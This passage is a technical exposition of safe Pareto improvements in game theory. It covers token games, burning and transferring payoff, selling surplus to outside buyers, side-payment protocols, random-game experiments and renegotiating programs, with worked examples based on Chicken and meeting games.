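The drivers have in effect turned their defaults into tokens, and this is the token game that failed in the previous section. Dare strictly dominates Swerve, so both drivers name Dare and get 3. A driver who would have got 5 in the original game loses 2.

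The remapping of the Seaway Dispute has the same weakness. A country that knows the table in advance does better by naming PN, which gives it 6 instead of 3.5 if the other country names PA, and 3.5 instead of 1 if the other names PN. Both countries would therefore name PN and get 3.5, so a country that would have got 5 by default would lose 1.5.

The one-sided promise in the temptation game also fails. If Player 1 picks T1 or T2 after making her promise, she is in effect choosing between R1 and R2, which is the disarmament that could leave Player 2 worse off.

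One remedy is to have the players settle their choices before anybody proposes a remapping. This works if the proposal comes as a surprise, but it can fail if the players expect it. Suppose each driver puts her choice in a sealed envelope, and both think that with probability q a mediator will later offer to replace a crash with a payoff of 3 each. If both choose Dare, each expects 3q − 9(1 − q), or 12q − 9. Swerving against a driver who dares yields 1, so Dare dominates once q is above 5/6.

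A less likely offer can also leave both drivers worse off than if remapping were impossible. Let q be the probability that the drivers assign to an offer. If q is below 5/6, each driver dares with probability 1/(6(1 − q)) in the equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. When q is 0, this probability is 1/6 and each driver's expected payoff is 8/3. When q is 1/2, the probability rises to 1/3 and the expected payoff falls to 7/3, even after counting the crashes that the mediator would prevent.

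A mediator may therefore help two drivers by rescuing them once, but drivers who know that the mediator regularly rescues people may drive differently. Their behavior can change even if they don't reason about the mediator. If a crash is always replaced with an outcome worth 3 to each driver, then whatever the opponent does, a driver does better by daring than by swerving, so daring will spread among drivers who imitate whoever has done well.

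### What could fix a default

Copying a public figure avoids part of this problem, because the player does not control what the figure does. Suppose a driver is known to copy whatever a certain champion did in a race the day before. Once she is committed to copying him, she cannot respond to a remapping by daring more often. But she could have chosen a bolder champion with the remapping in mind. She must therefore have chosen whom to copy before she expected any remapping, and onlookers need evidence that she did, such as a record of earlier races in which she copied him.

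If the champion's race is subject to the same remapping, he has the same reason to dare as she would have had. The forthcoming paper has a similar problem. Experts who know that a crash will be remapped to 3 each would be right to recommend Dare to their readers. The paper supplies a usable default only if it gives advice for the original game, without the remapping, and the players would have followed that advice.

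It is hard to check a player's claim that she would have followed someone else's lead, because the promise may prevent the default from being played. In Chicken, a timid driver could claim that she would have followed a reckless champion. If others believed her, they would treat Dare as her default, and she would get 3 against a driver whose default was also Dare, instead of the 1 she would have got from her real default of Swerve.

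The timing of the disclosure matters too, because a driver who learns the other's default before settling his own can take advantage of it. Suppose both would have swerved and received 3 each. If he learns early that her default is Swerve, he can switch to Dare, which leaves her with 1. A paper that nobody can read until both drivers have settled their defaults avoids this, provided nobody sees a draft.

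Software could make a default easier to reveal. The programs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* contain a default program that the other players can read, so they can work out what it would have done. But they cannot tell from the code whether its owner made the default more aggressive because she expected the programs to renegotiate. If she had deposited a copy of the default program with a third party before anyone proposed renegotiation, that would be better evidence that she did not, although she might have foreseen the proposal when she wrote it.

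## Adding payments: burning, transferring and selling payoff

Token games remain more widely usable, because a player may be unable to prove what her default would have been. But a token result can only be worth as much as some lottery over the original outcomes. In their follow-up paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld relax this limit by also letting the players destroy payoff, pay it to each other, or pay it to an outsider after the tokens are revealed. They had already counted promises of such payments as ex post verifiable.

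### Burning payoff

In the first extension, each player may promise to burn some of her own payoff after certain token results, for instance by destroying money. Burning can help even though the scheme must leave nobody worse off, because a result that raises one player's payoff may also raise the other's, and that second increase can prevent a match with the original game.

Hawk-Dove-Crazy, which has no ordinary token SPI, is an example. In its reduced game, Hawk beats Dove, Dove beats Crazy and Crazy beats Hawk. The full game adds the action Superdove for Player 1 and Refrain for Player 2. If Player 2 plays Refrain against Superdove, both players get 5. If he plays any other action against it, he gets 12 and Player 1 gets −2. Refrain is strictly dominated, and once it is eliminated, Superdove can be eliminated too.

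Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct a token game that moves each of Player 1's payoffs halfway to 6, her highest, so that v becomes 0.5v + 3. Player 2's payoffs stay the same. These are four of the nine results:

| Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the players promise |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 (Hawk/Dove) | 6, 2 | Play Hawk/Dove |
| 2, 6 (Dove/Hawk) | 4, 6 | Play Superdove/Refrain with probability 6/7 and Superdove/Hawk with probability 1/7 |
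| 4, 0 | 5, 0 | Play Superdove/Refrain; Player 2 burns 5 |
| 0, 4 | 3, 4 | Play Superdove/Refrain; Player 1 burns 2 and Player 2 burns 1 |

The ordinary token game failed on the third row because Player 2's payoff has to stay at 0, and every lottery that gives Player 1 more than 4 also gives Player 2 more than 0. If Player 2 burns the 5 he gets from Superdove/Refrain, his incentives don't change and Player 1 gains 1.

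The players could reach the same token payoffs with less waste. A coin toss between Hawk/Dove and the original outcome has expected payoffs of 5 and 1, so Player 2 would have to burn only 1 on average. Neither player has a reason to prefer this version, since they receive only the token payoffs.

For two players, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that an isomorphism SPI with burning exists in exactly two cases (their Theorem 1):

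- No payoff vector in the reduced game is Pareto-optimal in the full game.
- Exactly one is, it gives at least one player her highest payoff in the reduced game, and that player has at least one other payoff there.

The first case already allowed an ordinary token SPI. In the second, the players can move the favoured player's other payoffs slightly towards her highest and leave the other player's payoffs unchanged. Every other payoff vector can be improved for someone, and the players burn whatever the improvement gives to the wrong player. A Pareto-optimal vector that gives one player her lowest payoff does not need a separate case, because it also gives the other player their highest. If the other player could get more elsewhere in the reduced game, the first player would have to get less there, which is impossible because she is already at her lowest payoff.

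Only one row differs from the table for ordinary token games. There, a single Pareto-optimal vector that is at an extreme for just one player allows an SPI only if the players can raise all of that player's other payoffs without changing the other player's. Here, it always allows one. Chicken, which has three Pareto-optimal outcomes, still allows no SPI.

The new SPIs also benefit only one player. By a corollary of the theorem, if a two-player game has no ordinary token SPI, burning cannot produce an SPI that benefits both players. Burning makes SPIs newly possible only in games where the Pareto-optimal vector gives one player an intermediate payoff, and by the fixed-point argument that player's payoffs cannot change. Player 2 in Hawk-Dove-Crazy is therefore indifferent between signing the scheme and refusing it.

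Burning payoff also doesn't create new simple SPIs. If the players can agree on one result that is good enough for everybody, they gain nothing by destroying some of its payoff.

### Payments between the players

Transfers are more useful than burning, because the payoff one player gives up goes to the other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld introduce them with a version of Chicken in which Player 2 has a third action, Concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0 whatever Player 1 does. Swerve strictly dominates Concede, so the reduced game is ordinary Chicken. But Concede raises the highest available total from 6 to 8, and the players can share the extra 2 through transfers. After Token Dare/Token Swerve, for example, they play Dare/Concede and Player 1 transfers 3 to Player 2, which leaves Player 1 with 5 and Player 2 with 3.

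This game has no ordinary token SPI, but it does have one with burning. The burning column below is our own calculation and shows the most that burning can achieve. The last column is the SPI from the paper, which turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5:

| Default outcome | Default payoffs | With burning | With transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare/Dare | −9, −9 | −9, −5 | −2, −2 |
| Dare/Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 2.14 | 5, 3 |
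| Swerve/Dare | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve/Swerve | 3, 3 | 3, 3.57 | 4, 4 |

With burning, only Player 2 gains. In the first row, the players can get −5 each by crashing two times in three and swerving otherwise, but Player 1 then has to burn 4 to return to −9. With transfers, each player gains in three of the four rows.

If the players can transfer payoff, they can divide any total however they like, so they can produce a token result whenever its total lies between the lowest and highest totals in the original game. Letting them burn payoff as well adds nothing useful, because it would only make totals below the lowest possible, and those would leave somebody worse off than by default.

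Burning could still spare other people some harm. In the Seaway Dispute, instead of fighting half the time when both make naval claims, the countries could share control, worth 2 to each, and burn 6 each. Each country's payoff would still be −4, but no sailors would die in the fighting.

#### An SPI without dominated actions

In the SPIs of the earlier sections, apart from those based on known defaults, the gains came from dominated actions unless the players could simply agree on one outcome. Transfers remove this requirement, as Asymmetric Chicken shows. It is ordinary Chicken except that Player 1 gets 6 when she dares and Player 2 swerves, where he gets only 5 in the reverse case. Neither player has a dominated action. The token game applies 0.8v + 1.2 to Player 1's payoffs and leaves Player 2's unchanged:

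| Default outcome | Default payoffs | Default total | Token payoffs | Token total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare/Dare | −9, −9 | −18 | −6, −9 | −15 |
| Dare/Swerve | 6, 1 | 7 | 6, 1 | 7 |
| Swerve/Dare | 1, 5 | 6 | 2, 5 | 7 |
| Swerve/Swerve | 3, 3 | 6 | 3.6, 3 | 6.6 |

No token total exceeds 7, the highest total in the original game, so the players can produce all four results. In the third row, Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves, and she pays him 4 of her 6. In the fourth, they play Dare/Swerve with probability 0.6 and Swerve/Swerve with probability 0.4, and she pays him 1.2. In the first, they can reach −6 and −9 without burning payoff by crashing with probability 0.88 and playing Dare/Swerve otherwise, and he pays her 1.2.

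Without transfers, Dare/Swerve and Swerve/Dare were both Pareto-optimal, so nothing could change. With transfers, the players can improve on any outcome whose total payoff is below the maximum. Now only Dare/Swerve has to stay where it is, and Player 1's payoffs can move towards the 6 she gets there.

No other SPI with transfers gives either player more in any row. Player 2's payoff of 1 in Dare/Swerve lies between his −9 and his 5, so his transformation must be the identity. Player 1 can gain at most 1 from Swerve/Dare, because its total is only 1 below the maximum, so her multiplier cannot be lower than 0.8. The players therefore have nothing to bargain over, although Player 2 might resent getting nothing. Player 1 cannot buy his agreement with a fixed fee either, because if the default outcome were Dare/Swerve, she would get 6 minus the fee and the scheme would no longer be safe for her.

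The general condition, Theorem 3, covers any number of players. An SPI with transfers exists if no outcome of the reduced game reaches the highest total in the full game. The players can then divide the smallest shortfall equally and add a share to every payoff. If some outcomes do reach the highest total, an SPI exists exactly when there is a player who meets these conditions:

1. She gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes.
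2. It is her highest or lowest payoff in the reduced game.
3. She has at least one other payoff in the reduced game.

Ordinary Chicken fails the first condition, because each driver's payoff varies between the three outcomes that total 6.

Both players can gain even when no action is dominated. Take the heads-or-tails game from the section on token games, without its dominated actions. Matching gives Player 1 her best payoff, 4, and Player 2 his worst, 0. Not matching gives them 0 and 3, which is a lower total. They can therefore promise that if their tokens differ, they will match anyway and she will pay him 3.5, leaving them with 0.5 and 3.5. Her payoffs move towards 4 and his move away from 0, so both transformations are valid. They could also have given the whole extra 1 to either player, so they now have something to bargain over.

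Transfers also make some simple SPIs possible. The players can agree on one result and one set of payments if the highest total payoff is at least the sum of their best default payoffs (strictly more, if the reduced game has only one payoff vector). They cannot do this in the version of Chicken with Concede, because each driver's best default payoff is 5, which sums to 10, and the highest total is 8. If Concede were worth 10 to Player 1, she could accept the concession and pay Player 2 half.

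Linear programs can again find these SPIs in polynomial time. The program for burning is almost the same as the one for ordinary token games, except that the lottery only has to give each player at least her new payoff. The program for transfers is much smaller because it needs no lotteries. In the Seaway Dispute, it has four unknowns (a multiplier and a constant for each country) instead of 68. Both programs can also maximise the smallest of several weighted sums, so the players could look for the SPI that most helps the player who gains least.

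### Selling the surplus to an outsider

Transfers don't help in ordinary Chicken. If the drivers promised to swerve after a double dare, each would get 12 more than in the original game, and keeping the extra 12 would make Token Dare dominant. Giving it to a charity they care about wouldn't help, because that would also make a double dare less bad for them.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the drivers sell the right to this surplus before they play. They create a security, a financial contract whose value depends on the tokens, and promise always to carry out an outcome with the highest total. Here that could be Swerve/Swerve:

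| Announcements | Actual play | Payments | Drivers' payoffs | Buyer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Dare/Token Dare | Swerve/Swerve | Each driver pays the buyer 12 | −9, −9 | 24 |
| Token Dare/Token Swerve | Swerve/Swerve | Player 2 pays Player 1 2 | 5, 1 | 0 |
| Token Swerve/Token Dare | Swerve/Swerve | Player 1 pays Player 2 2 | 1, 5 | 0 |
| Token Swerve/Token Swerve | Swerve/Swerve | None | 3, 3 | 0 |

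The drivers never crash, but before the price of the security is added, their payoffs are those of the original Chicken, including the −9. They split the price equally, so if the buyer pays x, each driver gets x/2 more than her default payoff in every row. The token game is therefore isomorphic to Chicken, and it is an SPI if the price is positive.

Suppose the buyer expects the drivers to play the mixed equilibrium, in which each dares with probability 1/6. Both then announce Token Dare with probability 1/36, so the security is worth 24/36, or 2/3. If he pays that much and the drivers do play this way, each driver's expected payoff rises from 8/3 to 3, and their expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the highest total possible in Chicken.

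The drivers do not have to share the buyer's forecast. A buyer who thinks each driver dares only one time in 100 would pay just 0.0024, but the drivers would still gain. Even a driver who is sure the security will pay out should be willing to sell it for that price, since she believes she would otherwise have crashed.

The buyer has no such guarantee. He makes an ordinary bet, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld compare to insurance in reverse, because the players receive a fixed sum first and pay out when things go badly. They don't see this as a problem. An outsider has no stake in the game and no control over it, so he lacks the players' motive to misstate what he expects.

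Theorem 5 applies when a buyer gives positive probability to every outcome of the reduced game and to no others, and will pay something for any security with a positive expected value. An SPI then exists unless every outcome of the reduced game has the same total payoff and no eliminated outcome has a higher one, in which case the security would never pay anything. This exception covers games of pure conflict such as rock, paper, scissors, but few others.

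By Theorem 6, if the buyer pays the security's full expected value, and this is positive, the players' expected total payoff under the buyer's probabilities equals the highest total in the game. This is because they always carry out an outcome with the highest total, and the price offsets their expected payments to the buyer. Competition among buyers with the same beliefs could produce such a price, for example in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the buyer's forecast is wrong, the players may get more or less than this on average, but never less than their default payoffs.

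#### Keeping the sale from changing play

The argument assumes that the drivers announce the tokens they would have announced without a sale. Sauerberg and Oesterheld impose three conditions to ensure this.

Before the sale, the players may commit only to the token game. Otherwise they could raise the price by making bad outcomes more likely, for example by committing to strategies that often lead both to dare.

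The buyer must have no dealings with the players beyond the purchase, because he collects 24 if both announce Token Dare and could profit by arranging it. If Player 1 is going to dare, Player 2 loses 10 by daring too, so the buyer could persuade him with a bribe of 11. The buyer would make 13, and Player 1 would get −9 instead of 5.

The players must not learn anything about each other from the price. A driver who saw a price of 6 might infer a one-in-four chance of a double dare, which is the chance if each driver dares half the time. A driver who expected the other to dare that often would swerve, because daring is better than swerving only if the other driver dares less than one time in six. A third party can prevent such inferences by holding the money in escrow and keeping the price secret until the tokens are on the table.

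If no outsider will put a probability on the outcome, two groups playing separate games can promise their surplus to each other instead of selling it to a buyer. For example, two pairs of drivers could agree that whenever one pair announces a double dare, it pays 24 to the other pair. Each driver then gains 12 if the other pair announces a double dare, whatever her own pair does, so her incentives stay the same. The gain is now random, but it is never negative, and it can be positive as long as the other pair might announce a double dare.

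### Losses, limits and secret deals

Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that transfers are lossless, that payoff is linear in the amount transferred, and that nobody runs out of money. They do not work out what happens if these assumptions fail, but their examples are small enough for us to try working this out.

Losses on payments can eliminate an SPI. In Asymmetric Chicken, the players improve on Swerve/Dare by playing Dare/Swerve and having Player 1 pay Player 2 4, which leaves her with 2. If fees or taxes take a tenth of every payment, she has to send 4.44 for him to receive 4, and she keeps 1.56. If they take a fifth, she has to send 5 and keeps 1, which is her default payoff. A lottery would do equally well, since moving probability from Dare/Swerve to Swerve/Dare also lowers her expected payoff by 5 for every 4 it adds to his. Swerve/Dare is then Pareto-optimal again, so the SPI no longer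 exists.

A budget limit is less harmful in this game. Suppose Player 1 can pay Player 2 at most 1. After Token Swerve/Token Dare, the players could choose Dare/Swerve with probability 1/4 and Swerve/Dare with probability 3/4, and she could pay him 1 in either case. His expected payoff would still be 5, and hers would be 1.25. She would still gain, but only a quarter as much as before.

The outside-buyer scheme requires the players to have more money, because they must lose as much in money as they would have lost in a disaster. If each driver can pay only 6, swerving and paying leaves her with −3, and Token Dare becomes too attractive. To bring the result back to −9, the drivers would have to crash half the time and pay 6 each whether or not they crash. The security would then pay 12 after a double dare, and its value at the mixed equilibrium would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. If a conflict's worst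 outcome is the destruction of nearly everything a party owns, that party may have little left to pledge instead.

Linearity is a strong assumption for such large sums. Suppose the contract charges Player 1 a fine meant to lower her utility by 12, but she is rich and it lowers her utility by only 6. Her payoff when both players dare is then −3, and she prefers to dare whenever her opponent dares less than one time in three, compared with one in six in the original game. The contract's designers could set a larger fine if they knew this. But she has a reason to hide it, because a reputation for not minding the fine would help her only if it did not lead to a larger one.

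Secret deals are harder to guard against, because an onlooker who sees a payment may not see where the money ends up. Player 2 in Hawk-Dove-Crazy could "burn" his 5 by paying it to a friend who later returns it. A driver could also buy the security herself under another name. She would then get −9 + 24 = 15 from a double dare, so Token Dare would be her better choice whatever her opponent did. If he would have dared while she swerved, he would now get −9 plus his half of the price instead of 5. In both cases the promised payments are made on time and can be verified, but onlookers can't verify that the payer is really poorer afterwards. That loss is what keeps the token game isomorphic to the original.

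### Payments that change the game on purpose

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies payments with a different aim. Players use them to change one another's incentives until an efficient outcome becomes an equilibrium. The payments depend on the players' real actions, without tokens, and the new game need not resemble the old one.

The economists Jackson and Wilkie found that this can backfire when everybody makes unlimited promises at once. Geffner and colleagues illustrate the problem with another version of Chicken. The total is highest when Player 1 swerves and Player 2 drives straight, which gives her 1 and him 2. The reverse gives her 2 and him 0. Both get 0 if both swerve, and both lose 10 if they crash. Player 1 can promise to pay 20 if she swerves while he drives straight. That would leave her with −19, so she now does better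 by driving straight whatever he does. He therefore has to swerve, and she gets 2 without paying anything, but the total falls from 3 to 2.

Their remedy is to make promises small and gradual. In each round, every player pledges to transfer payoff to other players or burn it if particular outcomes occur, up to a cap for each outcome. The pledges are public and binding. The players then vote on whether to hold another round, and a single vote against ends the pledging. They then play the game with all the pledges made so far. The approach resembles the step-by-step disarmament that Deng and Conitzer studied, in which nobody gives up enough at once to be exploited.

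In one example, each of two players chooses A or B. Both get 0 from A/A and −2 if they choose differently, while B/B gives Player 1 10 and Player 2 −3. The only equilibrium is A/A. If Player 1 could make a single offer, she would pay Player 2 just 1 for B/B. He would then get −2 from B/B and could not gain by switching to A, but he would be worse off than in the original game, where he gets 0. If she can instead make offers over several rounds, capped at 1 per round, she can pledge 1 for B/B in each of six rounds, making B/B worth 4 to her and 3 to him. If either player deviates from this plan, they stop and play A/A.

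Player 1's first pledge already makes B/B an equilibrium. She keeps paying only because she expects that if she stopped, both would play A/A. The cap keeps A/A an equilibrium after any one pledge, so the threat remains credible, but the players have to expect each other to choose A/A over B/B. An SPI does not depend on such an expectation.

Geffner and colleagues prove a result about games with a *non-degenerate* equilibrium, which roughly means one that shifts only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. If a division of the game's highest total payoff gives every player more than this equilibrium does, then for some cap the protocol has an equilibrium that produces exactly that division. The players would be willing to carry out every threat in this new equilibrium. If they can only burn payoff, they can still reach any single outcome that is strictly better for everybody than the original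 equilibrium. They do this by pledging to burn payoff in other outcomes, so they burn nothing if they reach the intended one.

Without the requirement about small changes, the ability to make pledges can leave a player worse off. In another of their examples, the players start from an equilibrium worth 5 to each, but Player 1 can upset it with one pledge, however low the cap. She then ends the process, leaving only an equilibrium worth at least 9 to her and about 2 to Player 2.

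The theorem leaves both the starting equilibrium and the division of the gains up to the players. Geffner and colleagues suggest fixing a fallback, such as an equal split, but acknowledge that an efficient result is not guaranteed. They expect bad equilibria to stay close to the original ones, since any player can end the process after the first small pledges.

In Chicken, the drivers would still have to agree on which equilibrium they would otherwise have played before they could use the protocol. If it was the mixed equilibrium, worth 8/3 to each, the protocol can give them 3 each. If it was Dare/Swerve, they already have the highest possible total, 6, and no division of it gives one driver more than 5 and the other more than 1. If they sell the security instead, a driver who would have got 5 still gets 5, plus half of what the buyer paid.

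## How often these commitments help, and how players choose among them

The games in the earlier sections illustrate particular points, so they don't show how common SPIs are. To estimate this, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each size from 3×3 to 9×9, or 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, removed the strictly dominated actions, and searched each game for the best SPI of each kind. The best SPI is the one that adds the most to the players' total payoff, assuming every outcome of the reduced game is equally likely.

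The experiments excluded 2×2 games because a random 2×2 game with a dominated action always reduces to a single outcome, where a token game can do no more than an ordinary agreement. A standard search for delegates' altered goals was feasible for games of the size tested, and the main run took about 17 hours on a laptop.

| Commitment | Games with an SPI | Mean gain in total payoff | Games with an SPI if players also avoid actions dominated by a lottery |
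|---|---|---|---|
| Altered goals for delegates | 6.4% | 0.042 | 8.5% |
| One agreed outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 0.044 | 10.0% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 13.5% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 16.4% |
| Token game with transfers | 46.3% | 0.151 | 51.6% |

The mean gains appear to cover all the games, counting those without an SPI as zero. If so, transfers help in far more games but usually by less. When an SPI exists, one from altered goals adds about 0.65 to the total payoff, and one from a token game with transfers adds about 0.33. For comparison, the two payoffs in a random cell add up to 1 on average.

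Plain tokens allow an SPI in 9.0% of games, but this includes the 7.5% in which the players could simply have agreed on one outcome or lottery, since a token game can reproduce any single agreement. Tokens alone therefore extend SPIs to only another 1.5% of games. They add much more when combined with transfers, since a single agreement with transfers is an SPI in just 10.1% of games. Transfers raise the share for delegates with altered goals from 6.4% to 12.1%, a smaller gain than for tokens.

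Token games with transfers help so often because a game with random payoffs has exactly one outcome with the highest total payoff, which makes the conditions for a transfer SPI easy to meet. Often that outcome survives and is one player's favourite, as in Asymmetric Chicken, and only that player gains. In 33% of all games, or 71% of those with a transfer SPI, transfers allow an SPI that helps one player and leaves the other's payoff unchanged. If signing lowered payoffs even slightly, the player who gains nothing would have a reason to refuse.

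The last column of the table uses a stronger assumption, that players also never choose an action dominated by a random mix of other actions. Suppose one action gives a player 3 or 0, depending on what her opponent does, a second gives her 0 or 3, and a third always gives her 1. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but a coin toss between them averages 1.5 whatever the opponent does. Ruling out actions like the third makes the reduced games smaller and SPIs more common. The relative increase ranges from 11% for token games with transfers to 54% for token games with burning.

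Removing more actions can also eliminate an SPI. If the only remaining outcome is both players' favourite, they have nothing left to improve. Under the weaker assumption, some worse outcomes would remain possible, and an agreement to exclude them would count as an SPI.

### From random games to real disputes

The ranking of the commitments is fairly reliable, at least for random games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested all of them on the same games, and the sample is so large that the margins of error are at most about 0.2 percentage points. They repeated the test on 70,000 games with normally distributed payoffs and found a similar pattern.

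The percentages depend heavily on the choice of games, including their size. Fewer than one in 1,000 random 20×20 games have a dominated action, so almost all the SPIs that rely on dominated actions disappear. Without dominated actions, a transfer SPI requires the outcome with the highest total payoff to also be some player's favourite. We calculate that this happens in about 12% of random 20×20 games and 2.5% of random 100×100 games.

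When two parties divide a fixed prize, what one gains the other loses, so many outcomes have the same total payoff. Such ties rule out an SPI with transfers in ordinary Chicken, but they almost never occur among independent random payoffs. The 46% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for disputes over a fixed prize. On the other hand, real parties can look for new actions, while a random table contains only the actions drawn. Adding Concede to Chicken was enough to create an SPI with transfers.

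The experiment leaves out several kinds of commitment. According to the theory, disarmament and token games without lotteries would almost never beat a single agreement, because they need exact matches between payoffs, which almost never occur when payoffs are random. Players with known defaults, or with an outside buyer for their surplus, would have an SPI in nearly every game whose reduced form has more than one outcome.

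### The SPI selection problem

When a game has several SPIs, the players may disagree about which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. Suppose two firms would each get 2 by default. They could agree on an outcome worth 5 to Firm A and 3 to Firm B, or on one worth 3 to A and 5 to B. Both agreements are SPIs, but each firm prefers a different one. If neither gives way, each gets the default of 2.

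This resembles the bargaining problem that SPIs were meant to avoid, although the firms now risk losing only the improvement over the default. How serious that risk is depends on the default. If two countries would otherwise probably have gone to war, for example, the improvement may be most of what they have to lose.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld measure how hard the problem is by comparing each player's gains from different SPIs. In the example, A gains 3 from its favourite SPI and 1 from B's, so B's favourite gives A a third of its best possible gain. They also calculate the *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard compromise that maximises the product of the two players' gains. Here it is a coin toss between the two agreements, which gives each firm an average gain of 2, or two-thirds of its best possible gain.

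Transfers make this harder. If the firms can pay each other, B would most like to take the whole joint gain of 4 and leave A with its default payoff of 2. Each firm still gains 2 at the Nash solution, but that is now only half of the most it could gain.

The random games show the same pattern. The last two columns below are averages over the games in which both players can gain but have different favourites.

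| Commitment | Only one player can gain | Both can gain, same favourite | Both can gain, different favourites | Share of best gain kept at the other's favourite | Share kept at the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered goals for delegates | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% | 46% | 82% |
| One agreed outcome or lottery | 0% | 4.9% | 2.7% | 14% | 67% |
| Token game | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with burning | 2.6% | 4.9% | 3.2% | 14% | 68% |
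| Token game with transfers | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% | 9% | 62% |

Players disagree least about instructions to delegates. When both players can gain from such instructions, they have the same favourite 97% of the time, compared with 61% for plain token games and 37% for token games with transfers. This is probably because delegates can only use outcomes in the payoff table, so many games offer just one or two such SPIs. Lotteries and transfers create a continuous range of options, which gives players more to disagree about.

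The shares in the last two columns come from different sets of games, 759 for altered goals and 29,209 for token games with transfers, so they are not a direct comparison of the two schemes. A smaller share may also be worth more if transfers have increased the possible gain. The averages depend little on the choice of compromise, since three other standard bargaining solutions gave similar results.

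A more serious limitation is that the calculations assume both players know what each SPI is worth to the other. In practice, a player's valuation depends on how she expects the original game to go, as it did in the Seaway Dispute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that the players may misstate their beliefs for the same reasons as in the original dispute.

### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé) offers a partial solution for players who act through computer programs. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Unlike the players in most of the SPI literature, these players have probabilistic beliefs about which program they will face. Each submits the program with the highest expected payoff given her beliefs, which may be wrong.

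Their example is a game in which two people want to meet and have to choose a time:

| | Player 2: Slot 1 | Player 2: Slot 2 | Player 2: Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two players may fail to meet even if their programs can read each other's code. A cautious program might choose its owner's favourite slot unless the other program always chooses its own owner's favourite, in which case the cautious program accepts that slot. If each player thinks the other has probably submitted a cautious program, her best choice is a program that always chooses her own favourite slot. The programs then choose different slots, and both players get 0.

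A *renegotiation program* adds a second stage to whatever program the player would have used, which becomes its default. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default against that program.
2. If both renegotiate, it works out what their two defaults would do against each other.
3. It looks up the replacement that each program proposes for that outcome. A program may only propose outcomes that are at least as good for both players.
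4. If the proposals are the same, it plays its part of the replacement. If not, it plays its part of the default outcome.

If both programs propose Slot 3 whenever the players would have missed each other, two insistent players get 1 each instead of 0.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that a player never loses by offering to renegotiate, provided she is certain that nobody will punish her for it. No punishment means that when the programs fail to renegotiate with each other, the other program treats hers as it would have treated her default. If the other program does not renegotiate, she gets the same payoff as she would have with her default. If it proposes a different replacement, both play their defaults and she again gets that payoff. If it proposes the same replacement, she does at least as well. The paper assumes that she will renegotiate even when she expects no gain.

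### A guaranteed minimum

The players still have to propose the same replacement, so the selection problem remains. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé reduce it by letting each program announce a set of acceptable replacements. If the sets overlap, a rule known to both programs picks a Pareto-efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the defaults stand.

The players need to agree only on some common rule, as they need to agree on a programming language. This does not create another bargaining problem, because a player who dislikes the rule can change her set to compensate.

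The aim is to guarantee each player her *Pareto meet minimum*, the lowest payoff she gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the meeting game, the Pareto-optimal outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between them, so the minimum is 1 for each player. It is also 1 for each driver in Chicken, who would otherwise get −9 from a crash.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) illustrates the minimum with two countries dividing a territory worth 100. If they fail to agree, they fight a war that costs each of them 50. The minimum is 0, what a country would get by conceding everything, so the guarantee rules out losses from war but does not promise either country any of the territory.

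To secure the minimum, each player adds outcomes to her program's set that raise her opponent to his minimum if he would otherwise fall below it, but give him nothing further. These outcomes also leave her with at least her own minimum and at least what she would otherwise have got. If the players in the meeting game would have missed each other, Player 1 adds the outcomes that give Player 2 exactly 1 and herself between 1 and 3. Player 2 adds the outcomes that give Player 1 exactly 1 and himself between 1 and 3. Both additions contain Slot 3, so the programs can now agree on at least one outcome.

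The outcomes a player adds have to depend on the other player's program. Suppose Player 1 would otherwise have agreed to a lottery with an even chance of meeting in Slot 1 or not meeting at all, worth 1.5 to her and 0.5 to Player 2. If she always added Slot 3, the rule might pick it, and she would get 0.5 less than from the lottery. Against this opponent, she should add only outcomes worth 1 to him and at least 1.5 to her. Her program can do this because it can read his and work out what they would otherwise have agreed.

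The main theorem assumes that a player is certain the other program will not respond to her additions by withdrawing any outcome it would have accepted. It also assumes that the shared rule never makes anyone worse off when the programs add outcomes that both players like at least as much as the one the rule would have picked otherwise. Under these assumptions, each player does at least as well by making the additions, whatever program she started with. If both players make them, each gets at least her minimum.

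#### An objection to the no-punishment assumption

The authors originally defended this assumption by arguing that a player gains nothing by punishing the additions. *Update for readers*, a note attached to the longer version of the 2024 post, reports that Lukas Finnveden found this argument questionable.

In the meeting game, Player 1's generous addition can leave her worse off, though this example is ours. Suppose Player 2's program would have accepted Slot 1, which is worth 1 to him. Once he knows that Player 1 will offer Slot 3 if they fail to agree, he can refuse Slot 1 without losing anything, since Slot 3 is also worth 1 to him. By refusing, he may even get Slot 2 from some programs. If they end up with Slot 3, Player 1 gets 1 instead of the 3 she would have got without the addition.

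The note suggests a repair, but with little confidence that it works. Player 1's program would add the extra outcomes only if Player 2's program did not respond by accepting less, so Player 2 would lose the fallback if he tried to exploit it. In his research agenda, DiGiovanni agrees that the algorithm needs reworking because its unconditional fallback encourages exploitation. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but the argument that real players would satisfy them is incomplete.

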